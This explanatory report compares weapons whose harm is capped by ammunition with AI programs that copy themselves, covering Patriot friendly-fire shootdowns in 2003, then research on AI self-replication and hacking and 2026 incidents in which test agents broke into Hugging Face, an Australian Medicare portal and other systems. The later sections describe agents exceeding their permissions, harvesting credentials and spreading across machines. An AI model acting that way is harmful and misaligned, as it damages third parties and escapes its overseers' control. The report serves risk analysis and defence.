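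The ash is now disputed too. A 2025 trial report found no mercury in it, but a scientist whose work the survivors cite has objected to how the tests were done (Business Standard's *SC asks Bhopal gas victims' group to approach MP HC*). In September 2026 the state's High Court refused to accept a spoken assurance that the ash was within legal limits and demanded a written report. It was also examining complaints that several neighbourhoods near the plant still received contaminated water (ETV Bharat's *Madhya Pradesh HC Directs Pollution Board To Submit Report On Ash*, 2026).

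Union Carbide and its present owner, Dow, say the state government is responsible for cleaning up the rest because it took back the site in 1998. But Eveready, which succeeded the plant's operator, holds Union Carbide responsible.

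## Automated weapons: fast, limited by ammunition, and able to start a wider conflict

Some air-defence weapons can find, classify and fire at targets with little human involvement, so a mistake can kill people within a minute or two. A weapon's ammunition limits the harm it can do, but if somebody shoots back, the total harm can exceed that limit.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, mistakenly shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people.

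### Two friendly aircraft in eleven days

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen used by the battery's crew showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. The battery automatically sent a radio query, which friendly aircraft should answer with a coded signal, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

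The British inquiry found faults on both sides. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system.

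US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules. Its investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. This left the system in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready status (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned against relying on the automatic mode since 1992.

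On 2 April, with this precaution in place, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to his family's account in The Daily Universe's *Casualty of War*, he had radioed that something was tracking him and had about four seconds to evade it.

There are two versions of what happened on the ground. In Hawley's, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the command post ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the end of its flight and homed in on the F/A-18. In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each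 one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

If Hawley is right, the precaution failed because the officer did not realise that his order would fire a missile. Central Command's account is that people did decide to fire, in which case the three confirmations that looked separate all repeated the same mistake. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley considered unwarranted, but Central Command said that nobody would face discipline.

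It also took time to establish what had brought down the F/A-18. CBS News reported that accounts initially conflicted over whether it was friendly or Iraqi fire, and Hawley doubts that even the launch crew knew for certain.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles in that war. The exposure time was at least 11 days, measured from the loss of the Tornado to that order, although the crew that shot the Tornado down had only a minute to decide. The order also left troops largely undefended, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get approval. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

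The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley writes that the Army did not make their training much longer.

### Why a rare error was likely to happen

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights, but they made up 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a very low error rate per flight meant that a large share of the targets Patriot engaged were friendly.

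About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and together they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an official might reasonably approve a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces at each encounter. At that rate, millions of encounters would lead to hundreds of mistakes.

### Damage potential

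Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, uses the term *damage potential* for the harm that a failing system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how long a person takes to intervene, how much ammunition the weapon carries and how far it can reach. In the formula for bounded harm, H = min(rT, M), the danger of each shot and the rate of fire set r, T is the time a person takes to intervene, and the ammunition sets M.

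The form of human control largely determines T. If a weapon waits for approval before each shot, its operator can stop it after the first mistake. If it fires unless somebody intervenes, the harm depends on how quickly people notice and react. If nobody can reach it, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition, fuel or targets.

Suppose a battery in automatic mode holds 16 missiles, and a fault makes it fire one every 30 seconds at friendly aircraft. If operators halt it after two minutes, they prevent 12 of the 16 launches. After eight minutes the launchers are empty, and halting the battery prevents no further launches until someone reloads it.

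Scharre applies the idea to weapons that hunt for enemy radars. All of them could use the same sensor and make the same error, but the consequences would differ.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Most wrong targets per launch | What operators can still do after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile aimed at a particular radar | About 4.5 minutes | One | Stop firing more |
| Harpy, a munition that searches a wide area | More than 2.5 hours | One | Stop firing more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
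| Hypothetical drone that fires without approval | 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles can hit | Perhaps nothing until it returns |

Fuel therefore also limits the damage a faulty weapon can do. Even if nobody notices the fault, a HARM has only minutes to find a wrong target, while a drone might have a day and thousands of miles. Requiring approval for each target would reduce the drone's likely toll to about that of a single missile, as long as the operator noticed the first error.

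Scharre argues that Patriot's human operators prevented many more shootdowns in 2003. This is more convincing for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. Another aircraft with broken identification equipment could easily have met the same computer criteria as the Tornado, but Scharre himself thinks the events that killed White, the F/A-18's pilot, were so unusual that they probably would not have recurred.

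### The same fault in every weapon

Weapons of the same type usually run the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody had found the problem in testing. The pilots nearly lost their aircraft, although the fault did not make any of the jets fire.

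If the same fault struck 60 of the imaginary batteries at once, they could fire 960 missiles rather than the 16 that one battery could fire. Halting every battery after two minutes would limit the total to 240. A military might therefore need to warn 60 crews in the time it would normally have to warn one.

Going from one faulty battery to 60 raises the limit on harm about as much as six doublings would, but the limit doesn't keep doubling unless malicious software can spread the fault from one weapon to another. The military can lower the limit beforehand by using fewer identical weapons or loading less ammunition.

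Scharre considers human variety a protection against such failures, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Identical computers may do so whenever they meet the same conditions. The number of weapons that fail together depends on how common those conditions are. Every F-22 on that flight crossed the Date Line, but the Tornado was lost only because an overly broad classification coincided with a broken transponder.

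### When automation prevents mistakes

Automation can also reduce errors. In an exercise that UPI (2003) describes, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets that had strayed into their zone 50% of the time when jamming blocked identification signals. The rate fell to 6% when the automatic identification system was working. In Iraq, Patriot also worked as intended against missiles. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

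Scharre favours combining automatic and human control. For example, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft automatically, and a person confirms each target before the system fires. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* recommends weighing both the risks and the opportunities to improve the conduct of war.

Hawley is less confident about the human operators in this arrangement. Patriot operators spend almost all of their time watching a system that works, and people are bad at staying alert for rare failures. He thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. The crew member who guided an American bomb towards a suspected radar site in Serbia in 1999 had a much easier task. Because he was already steering the bomb by camera, he could react quickly when he saw what looked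 like a church, and he diverted the bomb to an empty field about three seconds before impact.

Crews can also shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot crews did, when a computer is not the main cause. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators described rushed training and failed equipment in a report released in December 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Commanders saw the mistake coming too late to give the warning call for friendly fire. Nobody died or suffered a major injury. In its summary, which SeaWaves reproduced, the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and crew members who did not challenge one another's decisions firmly enough.

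The *Gettysburg*'s crew was under strain from a Houthi counterattack. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the carrier group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had retaliated with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

### How a single strike can spread

Retaliation is the main way a weapon can lead to more harm than its own ammunition could cause. A mistaken strike does not copy itself, but the other side may strike back, and that strike may provoke another. Turning off the weapon that fired by mistake does not stop the exchange, because the next shot comes from the other side's weapon.

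The average number of strikes that each strike provokes works like the reproduction number in an outbreak. If every strike led to two more, a single mistake would lead to 1,024 strikes in the tenth round. Ten rounds would take ten days if each side needed a day to respond, and ten minutes if automated weapons responded in a minute. Automation could therefore leave no time for an explanation or an apology. The example is simplified, since real governments do not retaliate by a fixed formula and both sides would eventually run out of weapons.

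Mistakes between allies rarely lead to retaliation, but one in 2003 came close. According to Scharre, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 a day after the Tornado's loss. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange went no further.

An armed drone on patrol during a crisis could start a larger exchange of fire if it attacks a lawful military target without approval, before its government has decided to go to war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, warns that civilian policymakers and commanders may have different ideas of what such weapons can do. A leader could therefore order a patrol as a show of strength without realising that the drone might open fire.

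Scharre fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Researchers still disagreed about the cause years later, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators have since pursued measures that halt trading when prices drop too quickly. No regulator can halt a war, so opposing militaries would have to build in their own limits beforehand. The argument rests on an analogy rather than a known case of such a war, but waiting for one to test the argument would be dangerous.

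### False alarms and nuclear missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass on the warning. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

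Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. They could have called Washington on the hotline, but they would have learned little from a denial, since an attacker would also deny it. Nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had reported an attack, so the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war may be true but is unproven.

Scharre describes three other false alarms, taken from a Chatham House list of 13 nuclear near misses between 1962 and 2002.

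| Year | Cause of the alarm | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | A training tape left in an American warning computer | Officers initially believed a Soviet attack was under way, until radar showed otherwise |
| 1980 | A faulty computer chip | The US national security adviser heard that 2,200 missiles were coming and was about to tell the president |
| 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | The Russian president discussed a response with his commanders before they learned that it was harmless |

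Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1980, since 2,200 missiles would have been a plausible first strike. A few minutes help only if people can check the alarm against something that does not share its error, such as the radar in 1979. The record contains only false alarms that people recognised in time, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely they are to recognise the next one.

Nuclear missiles do not copy themselves, so nobody can fire more than the existing stock. But that stock is so large that the limit offers little protection, since a nuclear exchange could destroy human civilisation. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch or undo the deaths it causes, so almost all the time for correcting a mistake comes before launch.

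Governments can lower the limit in peacetime by agreeing to keep fewer weapons, and have negotiated restrictions on several kinds of nuclear missile. Safety procedures can fail even when the stakes are this high. In 2007, an American bomber carried six nuclear weapons between two bases without its crew knowing. The weapons then sat unguarded on the aircraft until staff found them the next day. Scharre expects automated weapons to be less destructive than nuclear ones but harder to manage safely, partly because more countries could obtain them and partly because militaries may trust their precision and take fewer precautions.

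## AI programs that copy themselves: what the 2025 and 2026 experiments measured

An AI program that copies itself can continue for as long as it finds computers to run on, whereas a faulty weapon stops when it runs out of ammunition. A full copy includes the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that lets it act. Running the model usually takes a powerful graphics processor, or GPU.

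In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether AI programs could copy themselves. In their main tests, all three told the programs to do so, so the results show what the programs can do when instructed, but not how often they would try on their own.

### Three tests with different starting points

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the easiest test, described in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They gave each AI system access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. They tested 32 systems ten times each, with a two-hour limit for the larger models, and counted an attempt as successful if the copy ran separately and responded to queries. Eleven of the 32 succeeded.

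That figure counts systems rather than attempts. The success rate was 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters (a measure of size) but 10% for one with 14 billion, so one success in ten attempts was apparently enough for a system to count. With so few attempts, the smaller model's true rate could be from about 2% to 40%.

The Fudan group had made a similar claim about two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). A commentary on that paper, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, found gaps in the statistics and called the copying task rather trivial, but accepted that the capability was plausibly proven. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Their tests also covered obtaining computers and keeping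 copies running for long periods, so their finding and the Fudan group's could both be right.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, made the task harder by requiring the program to break into each target before copying anything to it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments on targets it had built, each with one easily exploited flaw.

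*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how a program spreads through a whole network. In each of 15 runs, researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions released the program on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
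| Fudan, March 2025 | Access to the target machine | 11 of 32 systems copied themselves |
| Palisade, May 2026 | The address of a target with one easy flaw | A working copy in 0% to 81% of runs, depending on the model |
| Toronto, June 2026 | An undefended network in which every machine had a flaw | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines on average |

### What rose from 6% to 81%

In Palisade's best-known result, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year across three versions of Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic.

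| Model | Released | Runs, excluding refusals | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The increase is too large to be due to chance, even with so few runs. But all of it came from the steps after the break-in, because even the oldest version took control of the target every time. The targets were too easy to show whether the models had become better at breaking into computers.

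Opus 4.6 runs on servers that Anthropic controls and cannot reach its own weights, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead of a copy of itself. Qwen3.5-122B is an *open-weight* model, meaning that its developer has published the weights for anyone to run. The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 could install a different model on a machine it had broken into. Among models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate, at 33%, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time.

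These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 drops only to about 73%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drops from 33% to 15% because it refused more than half the time.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies, starting each stage from a successful copy. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of three successes in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. The targets differed, so the fall does not prove that later copies were less capable.

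Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain of copies outside the laboratory set-up, on rented machines. It started in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India without human help in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped it.

### A week on the Toronto network

The Toronto program was much slower. It spread to roughly three machines a day, reaching half the network in about five days, and then to about two a day until the week ended. Guan and colleagues describe the early growth as linear. Growth later slowed as the program ran short of new targets and only the most difficult machines remained.

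The program reached 20.4 machines on average and 27 in one run. The researchers inspected the machines directly to confirm that copies were running, rather than relying only on the program's own records.

A single attempt on a machine usually failed. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, multiplies the success rates of the separate steps and gets about 37% for a complete attempt. The program still reached 62% of the network because different copies kept retrying the same machines.

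The measured speed may be too high. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs, so they supplied a shared pool of processors for all copies in the main experiments. An attacker starting with a single GPU could face a bottleneck. In a separate test, the program set up its own working model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Where the figure of 13,000 copies comes from

Palisade also built a simulator that extends its measurements to a much larger outbreak. In one scenario, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Growth from one copy to 13,000 takes log₂(13,000), or about 13.7, doublings. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the doubling time is

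720 / 13.7 ≈ 53 minutes

The simulator combines the measured success rates and copying times with an unlimited supply of targets. A simple formula gives almost the same result. If every copy makes one attempt every a minutes and succeeds with probability p, the number of copies after T minutes is

N = (1 + p)^(T/a)

Air and colleagues report that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. If each attempt takes 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, twelve hours allow 16 rounds, and one copy would become 1.81^16, or about 13,300. Palisade's simulator may work differently, but in this formula the result depends heavily on the success rate.

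| Success rate per attempt | Where Palisade measured it | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours | Average time for one copy to make another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | 53 minutes | 13,300 | 56 minutes |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 1 hour 49 minutes | 96 | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 3 hours | 16 | 4 hours |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 9 hours | 2 or 3 | 12 hours 30 minutes |

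The simulated outbreak assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6, but the copies in the experiment ran Qwen3.5-122B. At that model's 19% success rate, there would be 16 copies after twelve hours instead of 13,000.

Palisade's researchers call 13,000 an upper limit, not a realistic forecast. If copying continued at the same rate, the supply of suitable machines would run out within a day. There would be about 170 million copies after 24 hours, each needing a machine, whereas Guan and colleagues put shipments of the types of GPU they used in the millions.

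The simulation estimates how fast copies could multiply if they never ran out of targets, while the Toronto experiment measured how much of one particular network a program could take over in a week. That network had 33 machines, enough for only about five doublings, so the experiment could not have shown 13.7 doublings however fast the program was. The simulation omits the shortage of targets that slows growth, so it cannot show that slowdown. The programs and targets also differed, so the ratio of the two speeds doesn't measure how much real conditions slow a program down.

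Anthropic also expects self-copying AI programs to spread slowly, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. On 12 October 2026 it reported tests of small models that might spread among poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes.

### When one patch no longer ends the spread

Slammer and WannaCry relied on flaws chosen in advance, so a machine with the right patch was safe from them. The Toronto program worked out a separate approach for each machine, so patching one flaw did not protect a machine that had others.

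Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, each with one of 20 flaws, and each flaw is on 50 machines. A worm that relies on one flaw can infect at most 50 machines, and patching that flaw ends its spread. A program that can use all 20 flaws could infect all 1,000, and the same patch would still leave 950 vulnerable. If the program's growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, the patch lengthens its doubling time by about 5%.

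Some weaknesses, such as careless settings and default passwords, have no patch, and only the machine's owner can correct them. The Toronto network included machines with these weaknesses, and the program broke into those machines about as often (55%) as into machines with known software flaws (52%).

The program can also exploit flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues added three machines with such flaws and let the program read public information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that patches slowly could therefore be attacked through a flaw that was unknown when the program was released.

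The program took days, while Slammer took minutes, because it needed hundreds of queries to the model to adapt to each target. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders longer to respond, but they expect the advantage to shrink as models and processors improve.

Five days is also short compared with the time owners take to install patches. Before Code Red returned, owners were patching 1.5% of machines a day. At that rate, five days would protect fewer than 8% of machines.

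### What would limit spread on real networks

Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have GPUs that could run these models. They gave their program the address of each target, so it did not have to search for reachable, vulnerable machines with GPUs. They consider that search the likely main obstacle to real spread.

The size of a model's weights is another obstacle. Those of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which take 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, doubts that anyone could move that much data through a company's network unnoticed every time a program reached a new machine. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes his description of the test environments as "like soft jelly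 in many cases". He expects even a moderately monitored company network to be much harder.

Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says the largest models currently need too many resources to spread this way. He is more worried about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet.

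Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had none of the defensive layers a real system would have, and that real websites rarely expose login details as their targets did. They argue that the types of flaw they used are common in practice, and that their main contribution is showing what a program can do after a break-in. Guan and colleagues ran no antivirus software or active firewall and let every machine reach every other, which they call a worst case. They chose the machines' flaws from official and industry lists of weaknesses that attackers use, and argue that better defences would not change the basic finding that such a program can sustain itself.

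None of these experiments measures how a program would spread through a defended network, as critics rightly point out. A success rate from a network where every machine is vulnerable doesn't apply to one where perhaps one in a hundred is. The objection about size is weaker, because it depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B is much smaller than Qwen3.5-122B, but it did better in Palisade's test and ran on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

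Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion, with caveats. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed it, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small models could complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

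### How quickly defenders would have to find each copy

The reproduction number, R, is the number of attempts a copy makes before someone removes it, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. At a success rate of 33% and 45 minutes per attempt, a copy takes about 2 hours and 16 minutes on average to make another. If defenders removed every copy sooner than that, R would be below 1 and the spread would die out.

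Companies are usually much slower to detect an intrusion. A 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues, gives a median of ten days. In that time a copy could make 320 attempts. Even at a success rate of 6%, it would produce about 19 new copies if suitable targets were always available. But if only one attempt in 100 reached a suitable machine, each copy would produce about 0.2 new copies on average, and the spread would die out even though nobody noticed it for ten days.

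Ten days is also longer than the entire Toronto experiment. If a company took that long to notice, even a slow program would have taken over most of a network as vulnerable as the one in the test.

The median may be too pessimistic for programs like these, because large transfers and busy GPUs leave obvious traces. But Air and colleagues say both are routine at companies that work with AI. Guan and colleagues say monitoring tools could recognise their prototype but might not recognise later ones.

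Defenders can also reduce the number of targets in advance. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, the Toronto group mainly recommends using AI tools to find and fix an organisation's own weaknesses and dividing its network into parts that cannot freely reach each other. Dividing the network works against any flaw, including undiscovered ones. If a company splits 1,000 machines into 20 isolated groups of 50, a program that enters one group can reach only the machines in that group, as long as the barriers hold.

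### Why recall would be difficult

Palisade could easily stop its chain of copies because it had rented all four machines, which were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The Decoder reports that the program crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region. But in a real outbreak, the machines would have belonged to different owners, and anyone trying to shut the program down would have had to deal with four legal systems.

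The choice of model also affects whether its developer can stop it. If Opus 4.6 were breaking into computers, Anthropic could cut off access to it and end its part in the attack, but the Qwen copies it had already installed would keep running. Pan and colleagues chose mainly open-weight models because a copy that depends on a company's server stops when the company turns the server off. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop copies this way, and deleting the published weights would not remove them from computers that already have them.

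The need for GPUs might make copies easier to find than Slammer's were, because GPUs are expensive and their owners may notice when something else is using them. On the Toronto network, however, only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs. Copies on the others relied on a model running elsewhere, so a search limited to machines with GPUs would miss most of them. As with Slammer, surviving copies could reinfect a cleaned machine if its vulnerabilities weren't fixed.

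Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns in Futurism's article that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiments do not show that this point is near, because nobody has measured how long copies would survive on machines whose owners were looking for them.

But a few surviving copies of an adaptive program could be more dangerous than the Slammer copies that remained after most machines had a patch or a filter. They could start spreading again when somebody publishes a new flaw, if they can read about it and still have a model to run on.

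## AI agents outside their limits in 2026: how long until someone noticed

The copying experiments measured how fast AI programs can spread when researchers tell them to. Whether people could contain such a program outside a laboratory depends partly on how soon someone notices that it has broken its limits. Several incidents in 2026 provide figures for how long that takes.

Beginning in April, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. None of the agents had permission to attack real organisations. The developers took between eight days and about sixteen weeks to notice.

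### Hugging Face: the victim noticed before the developer

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, in a test environment that it meant to keep off the internet. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the last agent action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

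| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
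| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

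OpenAI's detection delay was 8 days and 7 hours, counted from when the first confidential data left Hugging Face. It was eleven and a half days if counted from 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet. The response delay, from the alert until staff began to stop the tests, was 5 hours and 34 minutes.

The agents kept working during those hours. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, they had gained access to OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, where they read 956 entries. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

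Hugging Face noticed sooner. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had got in on Saturday, so the detection delay was probably at least two days, but the company gave no exact time. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. If the activity there stopped with the last recovered action, the exposure time was 58 hours, most of it over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

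Two days was a long time at the speed the agents worked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they went from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July (more than five a minute) and 3,892 on 12 July.

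Hugging Face used AI tools to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle records of a real attack, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was. On 17 July, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the break-in. By Willison's account, that reply is how OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. Until then, Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and it did not know what they had done.

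### An alert that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents were using the service to exchange messages, or why that mattered.

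OpenAI's detection date is therefore debatable. If it was 19 July, most of the exposure time was detection delay. If it was 27 June, detection took about a day after agents gained administrator access, and the response took another 22 days. The total exposure time is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the date. A more sensitive monitor would have helped little on 27 June, because staff saw the alert and let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

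### The Medicare portal: 54 days to notice and 30 more to tell

OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to look up public spending on medicine. The agent got past the Medicare portal's restrictions and reached files that were not public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which collects other press reports, gives most of the later dates.

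| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this in a review of past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
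| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The Australian government announces the breach | 98 |

OpenAI took 54 days to detect the access. Services Australia learned of it only when it read the email on day 85, a month later. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

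The agency was also slow to respond. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency then took four days to alert the country's cyber specialists and another week to contact OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

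None of these accounts gives the date the portal was repaired, so nobody can calculate the response delay from them. They describe an episode in June and mention no later access by the agent, which suggests that the harm did not grow while it went unnoticed. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The government said in September that three other public bodies might be affected, and Bot Mutiny counted four affected systems in October.

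A month's delay in telling the agency would have been far more serious if the agent had copied patient records or working passwords, because the agency could not have warned the patients or changed the passwords until it knew.

### Anthropic: months unnoticed and a day to find

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

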